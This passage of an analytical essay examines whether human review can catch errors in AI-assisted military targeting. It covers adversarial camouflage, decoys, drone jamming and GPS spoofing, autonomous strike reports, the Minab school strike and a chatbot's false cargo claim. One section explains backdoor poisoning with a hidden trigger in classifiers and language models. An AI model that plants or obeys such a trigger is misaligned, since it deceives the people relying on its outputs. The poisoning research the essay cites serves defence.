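A reviewer on a targeting crew who can guess how a pattern fools the software may recognise a trick. But if the software has already labelled the image "military truck", the same ability might lead her to see a resemblance that isn't there. Zhou and Firestone told people that a machine had labelled the pictures and asked them to guess its label, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether the label is right.

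In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that some altered pictures mislead people too. They designed small changes that fooled several image classifiers at once. They then showed people the altered pictures for about a fifteenth of a second, covered them with a scrambled pattern, and asked people to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". People made more mistakes than when the researchers had turned the same changes upside down before adding them, so a messier picture alone did not explain the extra mistakes.

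No targeting procedure limits a reviewer to a fifteenth of a second. An operator with two seconds has about thirty times as long, so the experiment does not show that the pictures would mislead her. But it suggests that a quick glance at one of twenty video feeds gives less protection than Danks's turtle example implies. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) later removed the time limit and found that faint changes could still bias which of two pictures people picked as, for example, more cat-like. The bias was small, and picking one vase as more cat-like than another does not mean that a person would mistake it for a cat.

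Designers are also trying to make physical patterns harder for people to notice. *VFACamou* (2026) says existing adversarial camouflage is easy for people to spot, and presents clothing patterns meant to deceive both software and people watching through drones. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) builds its patterns from patches in a limited set of colours to make them look more like the camouflage armies already wear. The paper explicitly does not claim that its patterns work physically, and says that printing, folds in the cloth and human factors still need controlled studies.

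A reviewer can't count on an adversarial pattern being garish. If it looks like ordinary camouflage, it should not surprise her on a military truck. She may still see the truck, which is what matters, but ordinary camouflage is also meant to hide it.

### Decoys that fooled people

Decoys work because they look like the real thing to the person or machine observing them. They require no adversarial mathematics, and armies used them long before classifiers existed.

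During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, Serbian forces made fake guns from logs and old truck wheels. They also protected a bridge by stretching plastic sheeting across the river about 300 yards upstream, and NATO aircraft repeatedly bombed the sheeting. *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (Barry and Thomas, 2000), a Newsweek investigation that drew on an unpublished US Air Force report, describes both deceptions and compares NATO's claims with what investigators found on the ground.

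| | Wartime claims | NATO's review, September 1999 | Found by investigators, according to Newsweek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | about 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | about 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | up to 450 | 389 | 20 |

Decoys explain only part of the gap, and how large a part is unknown. Crews could have counted the same vehicle twice, and the Serbs could have removed wrecks before investigators arrived. NATO stood by its higher figures, which also drew on sources such as pilots' reports and cockpit video. Still, pilots, intelligence analysts and commanders had looked at these targets, and some of them approved attacks on decoys made of logs and plastic sheeting.

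Ukraine also used decoys, with better information about how its enemy searched. *Ukraine lures Russian missiles with decoys of U.S. rocket system* (Hudson, Washington Post, 2022) reports that Ukrainian forces had built wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers. Russian drones spotted them and passed their positions to ships in the Black Sea. Ukrainian officials said the decoys drew at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. Those officials had an interest in making Russia look foolish, so the number may be exaggerated.

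A second person watching the same drone video might not have saved those missiles, because the officials described the copies as indistinguishable from real launchers through a drone's camera. Watching for longer helps only if something in the picture changes. A real launcher eventually drives away or fires, and its crew may be seen stopping to eat. A wooden copy shows none of this activity, though a clever enemy will move it at night.

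A strike on a decoy launcher in an empty field only wastes a missile, but if the decoy stands beside an inhabited farm, the strike also endangers civilians. The legal review also fails in that case, because the commander, mistaking the decoy for a real launcher, will have accepted some risk to the family on the farm to destroy a weapon that did not exist.

### How much time a person would need

These deceptions require very different checks. The review times below are estimates because the tests of patterns and reflectors measured how well they fooled software and did not time reviewers.

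| Deception | What a person could notice | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Faint changes to an image file | Not the changes, but perhaps a label that doesn't fit the picture | Seconds, if the two categories look different |
| Bold pattern on a vehicle | The pattern, and the vehicle under it | Seconds, if she is watching the video itself |
| Person under a box, or an unfamiliar viewing angle | Something plainly odd, or a classifier working outside its training | Seconds, or before the mission |
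| Reflectors in a radar image | Probably nothing, unless she is an expert | Minutes or longer, to get a picture from another sensor |
| Wooden launcher or canvas truck | Missing tracks, no crew, no movement | Minutes to days, or a report from someone nearby |
| Attack boat disguised as a fishing boat | A change in how it moves | Until it changes course, which may be late |

The first row is less reassuring when both labels could fit the same picture. If a faint change to an image makes the classifier label a bus as a tank, anyone can see the mistake. But if the change turns "civilian truck" into "military truck", the picture may show a plain grey truck that fits either label. The reviewer then has no reason to object, even with five minutes to study it, because the picture doesn't show what the truck is carrying.

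People can miss visible evidence even when they have time to look at it. Reifschneider cites an experiment with simulated security cameras in which two-thirds of the operators missed an obvious event in the area they were watching. Experienced operators did no better than beginners.

The disguised boat leaves the crew the least time to check. At 40 knots it covers five nautical miles in under eight minutes, which is enough time to radio it, send a patrol craft to look or fire a warning shot. But if it fishes among other boats until it is half a nautical mile from the ship, the crew has about 45 seconds after it turns towards them. An officer could notice the change in behaviour immediately and still have too little time to find out whether the person at the wheel is an attacker or a frightened fisherman.

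## What happens to the human check when signals are jammed or faked?

Unlike an officer watching a fishing boat from the bridge of a warship, a drone pilot sees only what a radio link brings her. An enemy who jams that link can cut her off before she has decided anything. False navigation signals are harder to notice than jamming, and they can send a drone to the wrong place even after everyone has correctly identified the target.

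### Why links fail close to the target

A receiver can use a signal only if it is strong enough compared with the noise that arrives with it. To see whether a jammer will succeed, compare the two at the drone's antenna:

*jamming ratio = (J ÷ S) × (d_S ÷ d_J)²*

- *J* is the jammer's effective power and *S* is that of the pilot's transmitter. Effective power takes account of how tightly an antenna concentrates its signal towards the drone.
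- *d_S* is the distance from the pilot to the drone, and *d_J* is the distance from the jammer to the drone.

The distances are squared because a signal in free space spreads out as it travels, so at twice the distance only a quarter of the power arrives. If a jammer has the same effective power as the pilot's transmitter and is a quarter as far from the drone, its signal arrives 16 times as strong (4²).

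Suppose the ammunition truck is 10 kilometres from the pilot, with a jammer of equal power beside it, and the drone flies straight towards the truck.

| Distance from the pilot | Distance from the jammer | Jamming ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 8 km | 0.06 |
| 5 km | 5 km | 1 |
| 8 km | 2 km | 16 |
| 9 km | 1 km | 81 |
| 9.5 km | 0.5 km | 361 |

The ratio of jammer strength to pilot signal strength at which a link fails depends on the radio, and some radios keep working when the jammer is far stronger. But the ratio keeps rising as the drone approaches the truck, so the pilot is most likely to lose contact with the drone just as she can see the target well enough to judge it. Hills and buildings can make this worse by blocking her signal as the drone descends.

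The pilot also needs the link to work in both directions to control the attack. Commands travel to a receiver on the drone, and video travels back to a receiver beside her. A jammer next to the truck is close to the drone but far from the pilot, so it will usually block the commands first. She might then see a bus pull up beside the truck and be unable to turn the drone away. If the enemy jams the video instead, she can still send commands but can no longer see what she is attacking.

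Jammers do not have to be near the target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who complained that Russia placed its jammers along the front line. Pilots then struggled to stay connected from the moment of launch.

Satellite navigation is much easier to drown out, because its transmitters are in orbit. A GPS satellite is about 20,200 kilometres up and has an effective power of roughly 500 watts. At the drone, the signal from a one-watt jammer 10 kilometres away is (1 ÷ 500) × (20,200 ÷ 10)², or about 8,000, times as strong as the satellite's. Receivers can pick out a satellite's known pattern from much stronger noise, but only up to a limit.

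### A wrong position without a warning

A navigation receiver calculates its position from the time signals take to arrive from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a transmitter that imitates the satellites with slightly wrong timing can shift the calculated position by whatever distance the enemy chooses. *Artificial Intelligence and Human-out-of-the-Loop* (Trzun, 2024) describes errors of tens or hundreds of kilometres. The paper also repeats an allegation that Russian equipment sends false signals 500 times stronger than the real ones, and calls this astonishing. On the figures above, a one-watt transmitter could produce a signal that strong from 40 kilometres away with nothing between it and the drone.

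When an enemy jams satellite navigation, the receiver stops giving a position and the pilot knows that something is wrong, but a spoofed receiver keeps giving a position, apparently with excellent reception. If the enemy moves the false position east by two metres every second, the autopilot steers west by the same amount to stay on its planned route. After 25 minutes the drone is three kilometres west of the route, while the pilot's map has shown it on course throughout. The same method works with height. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes attacks that make a drone register a much greater altitude than its real one, so that it destroys itself.

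An error in a drone's position can defeat even a careful human check, because people often identify a target by where it is. Analysts might spend a week establishing that a warehouse holds ammunition, and a lawyer and a commander might then approve a strike on its coordinates. Even if all of them are right, a drone whose estimate of its own position is three kilometres off will fly towards a different building.

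A pilot with live video might notice that a drone is off course because the river is on the wrong side of the road, but nobody can make that check on a long flight without video. Ukraine's defence ministry says some of its long-range drones now navigate by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite pictures (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). This could bring a drone to the right warehouse, but it would not reveal that families had started sheltering there after analysts checked the target.

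### What the drone does next

Somebody has to decide before launch how a drone will behave if it loses its link. There are five main choices.

| After losing the link, the drone… | Who identifies the target | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | No attack takes place | The truck escapes, and the drone needs a reliable position to find its way home |
| Waits for the link | A person, if the link comes back | The battery runs down and the truck moves on |
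| Aborts by landing or destroying itself | No attack takes place | The army loses the drone, and explosives may end up on somebody's land |
| Continues to a target that a person chose | A person, before the link failed | Nobody can call off the attack |
| Searches for a target of its own | The software | Nobody can correct the identification or call off the attack |

Waiting works badly if the drone stays where it is. Trzun writes that jammed vehicles go into an idle mode and circle aimlessly while they try to reconnect. In the example above, a drone that flew back from eight kilometres out to five would cut the jamming ratio from 16 down to 1, and the pilot might get her picture back.

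A jammed drone that continues to the target a person identified automates only the engagement, while one that searches for a target itself also automates the identification. Someone who wants a person to confirm every target could accept a drone that continues, provided the confirmation is still valid when it arrives. Supporters of advance limits could also accept one that searches within a set area for a set time. Those who want to restrict the weapons themselves have reason to treat a drone that searches when jammed as an autonomous weapon from the start, because the enemy decides when its pilot loses contact, even though she may approve every attack under normal conditions.

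How long a human's confirmation of a target stays valid depends on the target and on where the link failed. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour that loses contact with its pilot 20 kilometres from the target needs 12 minutes to get there. A truck doing 60 kilometres an hour could be 12 kilometres away by then. A warehouse will still be there, so letting the drone continue to its coordinates is easier to defend.

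### Locking on before the link fails

If the target is moving, the pilot usually locks the drone onto it before the link fails. ISW explains that the software stores an image of the target and follows it even if it moves.

The most quoted figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It puts the share of drones that successfully engage their targets at around 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. With autonomous navigation, crews could often do with one or two drones what had taken eight or nine. At a 15 per cent chance of a hit, a crew needs about seven drones per hit on average, compared with between one and two at 75 per cent.

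These estimates come from people who build and use the drones, not from a controlled comparison. CSIS also says the drones become "three to four times" more likely to succeed, which fits a rise from 20 to 70 per cent but not one from 10 to 80. A success often means a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The figures measure how often drones reach a target, but not whether the pilot chose the right one.

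ISW's account from a few months later is much less favourable. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said it worked only moderately well on the small drones that troops use at the front. It had trouble following moving targets. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The person may have identified the target correctly, but the drone did not stay on it.

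The two accounts also differ on distance. CSIS says the range of target recognition had increased from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in ideal conditions. The manufacturer ISW quotes said the cameras on pilots' drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. The two may be describing different cameras. Distance matters for the human check because locking on from farther away helps the drone do so before jamming takes effect, but shows the pilot less detail. For example, a drone might be flying at 100 kilometres an hour with a camera that covers a 90-degree view with 1,280 pixels from side to side, and its target might be a seven-metre truck seen from the side.

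| Distance at lock-on | Time until impact | Length of the truck on screen |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 11 seconds | 15 pixels |
| 500 m | 18 seconds | 9 pixels |
| 1 km | 36 seconds | 4 or 5 pixels |
| 2 km | 72 seconds | 2 pixels |

When a target is only two blurred pixels, nobody can be sure it is a truck, let alone tell whether it carries shells or flour. A zoom lens helps, and so does a separate reconnaissance drone whose crew has already identified the truck and can guide the pilot to it. Without either, a longer lock-on range lets pilots commit to targets they have barely seen.

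If the pilot did get a proper look at the target, the period when the weapon can't be recalled is less troubling than it sounds, since gun crews accept that they can't recall a shell once they fire it.

Ukraine was slow to adopt AI-guided drones at first. Breaking Defense (2025) put them at about 0.5 per cent of the country's drone purchases in 2024, and reported an outsider's estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. ISW still found no large-scale use in June 2025. Later reports describe a rapid change. According to Trench Art, a website on military affairs, short-range drones began to get the technology on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

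Pilots value AI guidance. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, relaying Reuters, quotes one who hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and said there was "absolutely no way" he could have reached it without guidance. The human check concerns whether the target was in fact a Russian tank, and better guidance does not settle that.

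### Drones on a cable

Both armies also keep pilots connected by using fibre-optic drones, which apply the decades-old idea of guiding a weapon by wire. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies, and the cable carries the video and commands, so there is no radio link to jam. ISW reports that when machine vision proved difficult in 2024 and early 2025, Russia and Ukraine both expanded their use of these drones, which are simple enough to build in large numbers.

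A cable preserves the human check better than automated final guidance does. The picture does not break up as the drone nears the jammer, so the pilot gets her best view in the last few seconds and can still turn the drone away if she sees a bus.

The cable also limits what the drone can do. The drone can't fly further than the cable's length, so it can't reach a refinery hundreds of kilometres behind the front. Carrying the spool leaves less weight for explosives or batteries. Trees, wires and buildings can snag or cut the fibre, and the drone then needs a lost-link rule like any other drone. The pilot still has to interpret what she sees, and a canvas decoy truck looks as convincing over fibre as over radio.

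Within its range, though, the fibre-optic drone weakens the argument that jamming leaves no alternative to autonomy. Two armies under intense jamming chose to have pilots fly drones by cable because autonomous software was not ready, and the approach worked.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that a Ukrainian unit had once sent out ten drones to find and attack targets without any human approval. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying there was no connection to the drones and no video, and that "Everything it sees will be killed". Glavnoe's *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, a Ukrainian news report on the same interview, adds that the drones flew three to five kilometres to a set part of the front before they began to search. Kokhanovskyy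 called it a test that nobody had repeated on a wider scale.

Tom's Hardware considers this the most compelling evidence yet that machines have killed people entirely on their own. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) adds the caveat "If true". That caveat is justified because Kokhanovskyy was not at the test and nobody watched the attacks. The reported result, "a couple of soldiers, one truck", comes from piloted drones that inspected the area afterwards, and on a busy front something else could have killed the soldiers. The date is also uncertain, because he said the test took place about two years earlier, during a counteroffensive, but Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023.

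All that is established, then, is that a named developer who sells drones has publicly made the claim. If he is right, the unit chose the area and the software chose every target within it. The software would have treated a flour truck or a soldier with his hands up like any other target there. The people who looked at the wreckage afterwards could have found such a mistake but not prevented it.

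Tom's Hardware notes that Ukraine officially forbids fully autonomous final targeting of people, although officials said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia exploded on 6 July 2026. Seven weeks later the New York Times reported that Ukrainian experts believed the drone had chosen its final target without a person. Their case, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises it, has several parts:

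- The drones in the attack carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six was sending radio signals.
- Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside.
- The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted. Experts read its stored terrain images, and also code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

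The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but it doesn't show that software chose the target, since a cruise missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot. The code is better evidence on that point, but its description comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the photos that it made them. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people did not appear in the article.

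If the Ukrainian account is correct, an operator still made an important choice by programming the drone to fly to the petrol station, where the software was to pick something to hit, such as a propane tank. That puts the attack somewhere between continuing to a chosen target and searching for a new one. The Insider adds that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it reached its apparent target. On that version, the software's choice of target did not directly cause the deaths, because the drone hit an obstacle on its way to a civilian site where a person had sent it.

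An operator with live video would have had a last chance to see people at the station and break off the attack, though he might not have done so, because someone had already chosen a petrol station as the target. The drone apparently never had a link, so jamming during the flight did not take that chance away. Its designers had given up any means of calling it back so that there would be no link to jam.

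The technique may not be new. ISW reported in 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day of a type that reportedly selected its own targets and struck without an operator's approval. Meduza, citing Ukraine's former defence minister, reports that Ukraine is running similar tests in occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths so far. Until then, Meduza says, both sides had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto targets that an operator had chosen.

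### An oil depot in Latvia

On 7 May 2026 two drones crossed from Russian airspace into Latvia and hit an empty fuel depot at Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border. They damaged four tanks and injured nobody. Three days later Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and had been heading for targets in Russia (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Latvia's defence minister lost his job over the incident.

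There is little doubt about who launched the drones or what they hit, but why they went there is less certain. The foreign minister said Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them. Höller calls this the strongest public confirmation yet of such a tactic, but the claim comes from a government whose drones had just hit a friendly country. Soon after the strike, Latvian investigators were also checking whether Russia had captured and reused Ukrainian drones, according to *Drony spadły na Łotwę! Smutne słowa dowódcy armii*, a report in the Polish newspaper Super Express. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, gives Russian jamming only as a possible explanation.

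"Diverted" could also mean jamming, which would have let the drones drift, or spoofing, which would have let the Russians choose their direction. A malfunction is possible too. Latvia's Ministry of Defence was similarly cautious about a later case, in which allied fighters shot down another Ukrainian drone over Latvia on 14 August. The ministry said in *Balvu novadā notriektais drons bija Ukrainas bezpilota lidaparāts* that Russian electronic warfare had "most likely" brought the drone there.

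These reports do not establish that the drones at Rēzekne chose the depot themselves, but the case shows how a false position could combine with automated guidance. Suppose a planner sends a drone to a Russian oil depot, and its software looks for fuel tanks on arrival. If a false signal takes the drone to Latvia, it may find real fuel tanks there. The drone is then in the wrong country, even though the planner chose a proper target and the software correctly recognised a tank. Checking that the image shows a fuel tank would not reveal the mistake, but checking the drone's position against a source other than satellites might.

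### What aborting costs

Governments increasingly treat jamming as a reason to loosen the rules. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that a person always choose the target, and that one of them argued "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". TecnoAndroid writes that Al Carns, the British armed forces minister, has suggested that removing the person may be necessary in exceptional circumstances.

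The simplest alternative is to forbid a drone from attacking once it loses contact with its pilot. But the truck then gets through, and its shells may kill soldiers the next day. Aborting can also be dangerous because an armed drone has to come down somewhere. If it comes down intact, the enemy can study it, as the Ukrainians did with Russian drones that failed to explode.

Suppose the pilots of 100 drones have each correctly identified a military truck on a road that civilians also use. After the pilots lock on, jamming cuts them off from 60 of the drones. Assume that every drone that attacks hits something, and that one lock in 20 slips onto another object. Assume also that half of the trucks the software picks for itself are civilian, as in the earlier example of a classifier that was right 98 per cent of the time on a road with few military trucks.

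| Rule for the 60 drones | Military trucks hit, out of 100 attacks planned | Wrong objects hit |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | 40 | 0 |
| Continue to the chosen truck | 97 | 3 |
| Search for a new one | 70 | 30 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why jamming is a much better argument for continuing than for searching. The jammer stops the pilot from steering or changing her mind, but it does not undo her identification of the target. Replacing that identification with the software's own choice means fewer hits on military trucks and more wrong hits. Continuing gains 57 military trucks but also causes three wrong hits. Many commanders would accept that if the three were likely to be bushes or debris, but they should be more reluctant in a street where the nearest other object is a bus.

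Searching can help only when the pilot loses contact before she has found a target. If all 60 drones were in that position, letting them search would destroy 30 military trucks and 30 civilian ones that an abort rule would have spared. On a road that really is closed to civilians, the number of civilian trucks destroyed could fall close to zero, and the case for searching would be far stronger. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* calls for clear limits of this kind on where and when weapons that keep learning after deployment may operate, along with a reliable way to intervene. Jamming can block intervention, which leaves the limits on place and time as the main safeguard.

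The argument from jamming also applies to fewer weapons than its supporters sometimes imply. The crew of a ship's gun can control it through a cable, so an enemy can't cut them off from it by jamming a radio link. If they let the gun fire automatically, it is because missiles arrive too fast for people to respond. Jamming mostly cuts people off from weapons they have sent some distance away to attack. Aborting such an attack usually means losing a drone and an opportunity, though troops about to be overrun who are counting on that drone would consider the loss greater.

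## Can a person catch false data that reaches the person too?

A cable protects the link between a crew and its gun, but it can still carry false data. A reviewer may have a clear screen, plenty of time and the authority to refuse, and still approve a wrong attack because the information she sees is false. Whether she can catch the mistake depends on where the false information entered the system and whether she has any evidence from another source.

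### How false data gets in

An enemy who wants to poison a classifier has to get bad examples into its training data. Engineers often collect pictures from the internet or buy them from contractors, which gives the enemy several places to plant bad examples. Mislabelling pictures at random makes the classifier worse at everything, which testers would probably notice. A *hidden trigger*, also called a backdoor, is harder to find because the classifier works normally unless a picture contains one particular feature.

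Suppose the training collection holds 100,000 pictures of trucks, none with a blue water tank on the roof, and an enemy adds 200 pictures of civilian trucks with blue roof tanks, all labelled "military". In training, the easiest way for the classifier to match these 200 labels is to treat a blue tank as a sign of a military truck. The false pictures make up only 0.2 per cent of the collection, but they are its only evidence about blue tanks.

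This may help to explain a 2025 result that surprised many people. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of four sizes, the largest about 20 times as big as the smallest. They added documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. About 250 of these were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest had trained on far more clean text. For the largest model, these documents were roughly 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

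The experiment did not test image classifiers or military software, and a person could easily tell gibberish from an intelligence report. But it casts doubt on the idea that poisoned data becomes harmless when the training set is very large.

Poisoning corrupts the label but not the scene, so a reviewer watching the video still sees a civilian truck and may find a reason to disagree. Forged images and documents are worse for her because she and the software both rely on them. An enemy could photograph shell crates in one barn and post the picture as if it showed another. Reusing an old photograph with a new date is even easier, and studying the pixels won't expose it because nobody has altered them.

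Tracking data can also show ships where they are not. Most large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists mainly to prevent collisions. AIS does not verify the sender. A crew can transmit a false position, and an outsider can invent a whole voyage and feed it to the websites that collect these reports.

In June 2021, AIS data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa at night and sailing to within about two nautical miles of Sevastopol, where Russia bases its Black Sea Fleet. Sutton (2021) reported in *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified Near Russian Black Sea Naval Base* that live webcams showed both ships still in port. The webcams exposed the false voyage because they did not depend on AIS. A second tracking website might have shown the same voyage if it used the same feed.

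A database entry can become false without anyone touching it, simply because the world changes. If a share *r* of the sites in a database changes use each year and nobody updates the entries, the share that is out of date after *t* years is:

*share out of date = 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ*

If 1 per cent of sites change use each year (an invented rate), about 96 of every 1,000 entries will be wrong after ten years. Many of those changes would be harmless, but a few barracks may have become clinics or flats.

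Finally, a language model can invent a fact. It works by predicting plausible text, and its output sometimes includes confident claims that none of its documents support.

### A Chinese ship and its cargo

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command was looking into a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN reported the incident on 18 September, citing four unnamed people. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's report, the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

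The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product. Officers who received the report had little reason to suspect that its central claim came from a chatbot, and they prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report again and stopped the operation.

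One person passed the error on and others caught it. Schuler says they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that they found AI had produced the contents and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. So they traced the claim to its origin, but there is no report that anyone inspected the ship or checked with the port where it had loaded. CNN could not establish what the cargo was.

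Tracing the claim was enough to stop the boarding, because officials only needed to know that the report gave them no good reason to board. The analyst could have made the same check earlier by comparing the chatbot's conclusion with the manifest intelligence. Nobody has explained publicly why the analyst did not, or why the officials looked again when they did. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that it is not known what checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation.

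The case is only partly encouraging, because the second look came after the aircraft had taken off, and the reporting doesn't show whether a procedure required it or someone happened to have doubts. CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred before and that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify information from AI. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, so the account rests on the four unnamed sources.

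### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials who were involved in an internal Pentagon investigation and spoke to Bloomberg. Their account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

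Reported death tolls from the school strike differ. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* gives two early figures that the agency had not confirmed. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's count, and *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) gives Iranian state media's count.

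| Who gave the figure | People killed |
|---|---|
| Iranian Red Crescent | 175 |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | 150 students (no total for adults) |
| Prosecutor in Minab, early April | 156, including 120 students and 26 teachers |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 teachers |
| Bloomberg | more than 150, including at least 123 children |

The prosecutor's count is the most detailed. Besides the students and teachers, it lists seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. The count comes from an official of a country at war, but outsiders can check an itemised list more easily than a round number.

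The investigators' clearest finding is that the American targeting database was out of date. It still listed the school's site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of Iran's military. The land had once been part of a Guard compound, but commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

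In 2019 an American intelligence analyst recorded the changes in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

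Human review failed in several places. Aydogan, citing a July CNN report, writes that the target-development platform displayed alerts when old information needed rechecking. Commanders set them aside to move quickly. "It was obviously old info," one source told CNN. American doctrine makes *target vetting*, a check of the intelligence behind a target, optional. It is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab site.

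Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review it either. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut their team at Central Command, which carried out the strike, from ten people to one. The officials said such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about this site, but someone would at least have had the job of asking who was using the building at the time.

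The role of AI is easy to overstate. Staff entered the site under its old classification into Maven, a Palantir system that combines more than 150 kinds of data. The site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes. The investigators found that some staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

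Those two accounts are compatible, because a program can work as designed and still do harm if people think it performs a check that it doesn't. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people for the error. The Decoder relays earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But no published finding shows that a language model chose the school or that a classifier misread a picture of it, and the false classification dated from before the war.

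CNN's account and Bloomberg's are harder to reconcile. If the targeting platform warned of stale data, it is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to do so. Perhaps the alerts appeared in a system the staff were not using. The Pentagon's report might settle this, but by mid-October officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest.

UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, which Article 57 requires, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on their report. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the programme that grew into Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

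Minab and the Chinese ship show how easily a false statement can get past several people once it is in a database or a formal report, and an enemy who planted false data would be counting on that. The two cases can't show how often an enemy would succeed in planting it, because neither is known to involve enemy deception. Nobody has reported that China planted a false cargo list, and the school in Minab had its own website.

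### Why extra reviewers may add little

In Minab, analysts, lawyers and commanders could each have stopped the strike. If all of them read the same database entry, though, they were in effect one check. Suppose that a building is civilian and that there is a chance *c* that the shared record wrongly calls it military, in which case everyone who reads the record approves the strike. If the record is right, each reviewer still has a chance *e* of wrongly approving by her own mistake. The chance that all *n* reviewers approve is then:

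*chance of a wrong approval = c + (1 − c) × eⁿ*

Adding reviewers quickly shrinks the second part but leaves *c* unchanged. The table below shows the results with invented values of 5 per cent for *c* and 10 per cent for *e*. In the last column, each reviewer has her own source, and each source has a separate 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

| Reviewers | All read the same record | Each has her own source |
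|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 6% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5% | less than 0.01% |

Going from three reviewers to five adds almost no protection if they all rely on the same record. It can even do harm, because a commander who sees five signatures may be less likely to ask where the information came from. An enemy who plants a forged document is trying to raise *c*, and better training for reviewers doesn't prevent this because it lowers *e* instead. The reviewer who had only the corrupted feed caught few false targets for the same reason.

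### What makes a source independent

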